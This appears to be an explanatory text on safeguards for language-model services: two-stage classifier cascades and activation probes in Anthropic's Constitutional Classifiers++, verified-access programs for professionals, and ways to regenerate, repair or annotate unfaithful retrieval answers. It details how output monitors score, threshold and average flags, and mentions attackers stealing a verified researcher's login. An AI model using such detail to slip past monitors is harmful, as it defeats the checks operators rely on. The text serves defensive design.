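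### Cascades

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. Kramár and colleagues cite Viola and Jones, who showed in 2001 that a fast first check could discard most candidates when detecting objects in images.

In the usual design, the service acts only if both stages flag the text. The second stage removes many of the first stage's false positives, but it never receives the harmful texts that the first stage missed. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the second catches 90% and flags 1%. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 88% of harmful requests and flags at most 1% of harmless ones. The second classifier, which takes more compute, has to process only about a tenth of the traffic.

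*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two such cascades, which Anthropic built because its single classifier for whole exchanges used too much compute. In the first cascade, the second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task, and the first stage is a model that uses about a third as much compute. The first stage escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the first stage uses 0.33 units on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Further savings had to come mainly from reducing the first stage's compute.

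The second cascade saves computation by replacing the first stage with a probe on Claude's own activations. For example, the paper calculates that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
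| First generation, separate checks of prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth of the first cascade's, but it didn't lower the refusal rate. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%. Compared with the first-generation version in the table, the drop is 32%. The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may also have affected the figures.

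In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries. That is about 55,000 in every million, while the full system would refuse only 500. An operator who refused everything the probe flagged would refuse 110 times as many queries. Some of the 500 may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

The second stage combines its own score with the probe's instead of ignoring the first result:

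final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the larger classifier both output scores as logits. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores correlated less with each other than two ordinary classifiers' scores did, which helps explain why combining the probe with the larger classifier worked. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, so scientists benefit when the second stage checks its flags.

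Anthropic also trained the probe to avoid brief false alarms. The system checks an answer as Claude writes it, so one flag can cut off the rest. To reduce this risk, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens during training and keeps a running average in use. A single odd word is then unlikely to stop the answer, but a harmful passage can still raise the average over several words.

Other cascades escalate only texts whose scores fall in a band around the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) varied the width of this band. A wider band sends more text to the slower stage and reduces misses. On most of the datasets, the extra computation changed F1 by only a few thousandths. For toxic text, the faster classifier's threshold was unusually low, at 0.15, and widening the band sent most texts to the last stage. Average processing time rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds.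 A developer who changes the threshold should also check how many texts now fall within the band.

### Verified access for professionals

Some false positives will remain even with a classifier that interprets text perfectly, because a pharmacologist and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words. Under verified access, the operator checks who the user is and relaxes some safeguards for approved people or organisations.

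Verifying users' professions changes the base rate. Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain question about a toxin intends serious harm (0.1%), compared with one in 100,000 verified pharmacologists (0.001%). The threshold calculated earlier for help with a biological weapon was 0.01%, so the operator should block the question from the public and answer it for the pharmacologists.

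Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a company's defences. The classifiers block both by default. Members of the free Cyber Verification Program can do the dual-use work, but ransomware is still blocked for them. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two business days. Applicants must let it retain their data, and an approval covers only one organisation's account, so an approved security researcher may still face blocks in her personal workspace.

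The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. It also has a programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber.

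Vetting people also produces both kinds of error. Anthropic expects to wrongly decline some eligible applicants and lets them appeal. Students and independent researchers may have particular trouble proving that their work is legitimate. A wrongly approved attacker gets relaxed safeguards on every later request, whereas a classifier's miss usually lets through only one request. An attacker could also steal an honest researcher's login. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it checks an organisation's information security, as well as its legitimacy and compliance with company policies, before exempting users from the classifiers.

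### Regenerating an unfaithful answer

When a detector flags an unfaithful answer, the user usually still needs a correct one. The simplest response is to have the chatbot try again. Suppose 10% of its answers are unfaithful, and the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones. Out of 100 first attempts, 81 faithful answers and 2 unfaithful ones pass. If each new attempt has the same chance of being unfaithful, regenerating until an answer passes reduces the share of unfaithful answers from 10% to 2/83, or 2.4%.

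Regeneration is much less effective when the chatbot repeats its errors. If it makes the same mistake every time and the detector has an independent 20% chance of missing it at each attempt, the mistake has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts. An operator should therefore limit the number of attempts. HALO can instead search for new source passages, pass the question to a person, or tell the user that it lacks the information. Răduță and colleagues argue that in regulated businesses, declining to answer almost always costs less than giving a confident wrong answer.

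### Repairing the unsupported claims

Repairing a flagged answer changes the faulty part and keeps the rest. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three methods on 916 answers from RAGTruth that a fine-tuned detector had flagged. Human annotators had marked errors in 740 of these answers and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 unfaithful answers, which none of the methods could repair because they were never flagged.

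The system split each answer into claims and had a language model check them against the source. It found 3,014 of the 7,926 claims insufficiently supported and treated them in one of three ways:

- Deletion removed all of them.
- Substitution replaced a claim with the most similar passage from the source, or deleted the claim if the passage failed a second check.
- Rewriting had a language model correct the claim. If the correction failed the check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

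The second check rejected new text containing numbers, dates or names that were not in the source. Three language models then judged the repaired answers. The percentages in the table are rounded, and some are calculated from the differences that Mulakkayala and colleagues report.

| | Unrepaired | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged unfaithful by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
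| Judged unfaithful by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged unfaithful by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept, all answers | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Text kept, answers without marked errors | 100% | 74.6% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

According to all three judges, deletion removed the most unfaithful text, but it also removed more than a third of the average answer. Part of its advantage comes from this shortening, because a shorter answer contains less for a judge to flag. The figures for remaining errors are too unreliable to take literally. Before any repair, Qwen labeled 74% of the answers with no marked errors as unfaithful, so it would probably have flagged many answers even if every error had been repaired.

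The system changed 147 of the 176 answers in which people had found no errors, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of those 147. Mulakkayala and colleagues can't say how much this damaged the answers, because the annotators may have overlooked some unsupported claims. But according to the human annotations, most of the claims the checker flagged were supported.

The system repaired every claim with a support score below 0.50. Lowering this limit to 0.10 would have left 451 more supported claims untouched, but also 83 more unsupported ones. Which limit is better depends on the use. Someone summarizing a medical record might accept more deletions than someone writing a restaurant description.

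Individual repairs show why the amount of text kept is a poor measure of quality. One claim combined an unsupported arrest date with a supported prison sentence. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." In a restaurant description, substitution replaced a claim about the classy, casual ambience with a complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". This counted as kept text, although it no longer described the ambience. Nobody assessed whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

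### Showing the source passage

An operator can leave the answer unchanged and show the relevant source passage beside each flagged sentence. In the Moon answer, the reader could see the two passages about Armstrong and Aldrin together and decide that the flag on Aldrin was a mistake. For Collins, the service could display a note that it found no supporting passage. A false positive then takes the reader a few seconds to check and doesn't remove any correct text.

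This works best for short answers and readers who have a reason to check them. A lawyer preparing a court filing would probably read the passage, but someone asking a casual question might not. The service also has to find the right passage. If it shows only the sentence about the length of the moonwalk beside the claim about Collins, a hurried reader may assume the source supports the whole claim.
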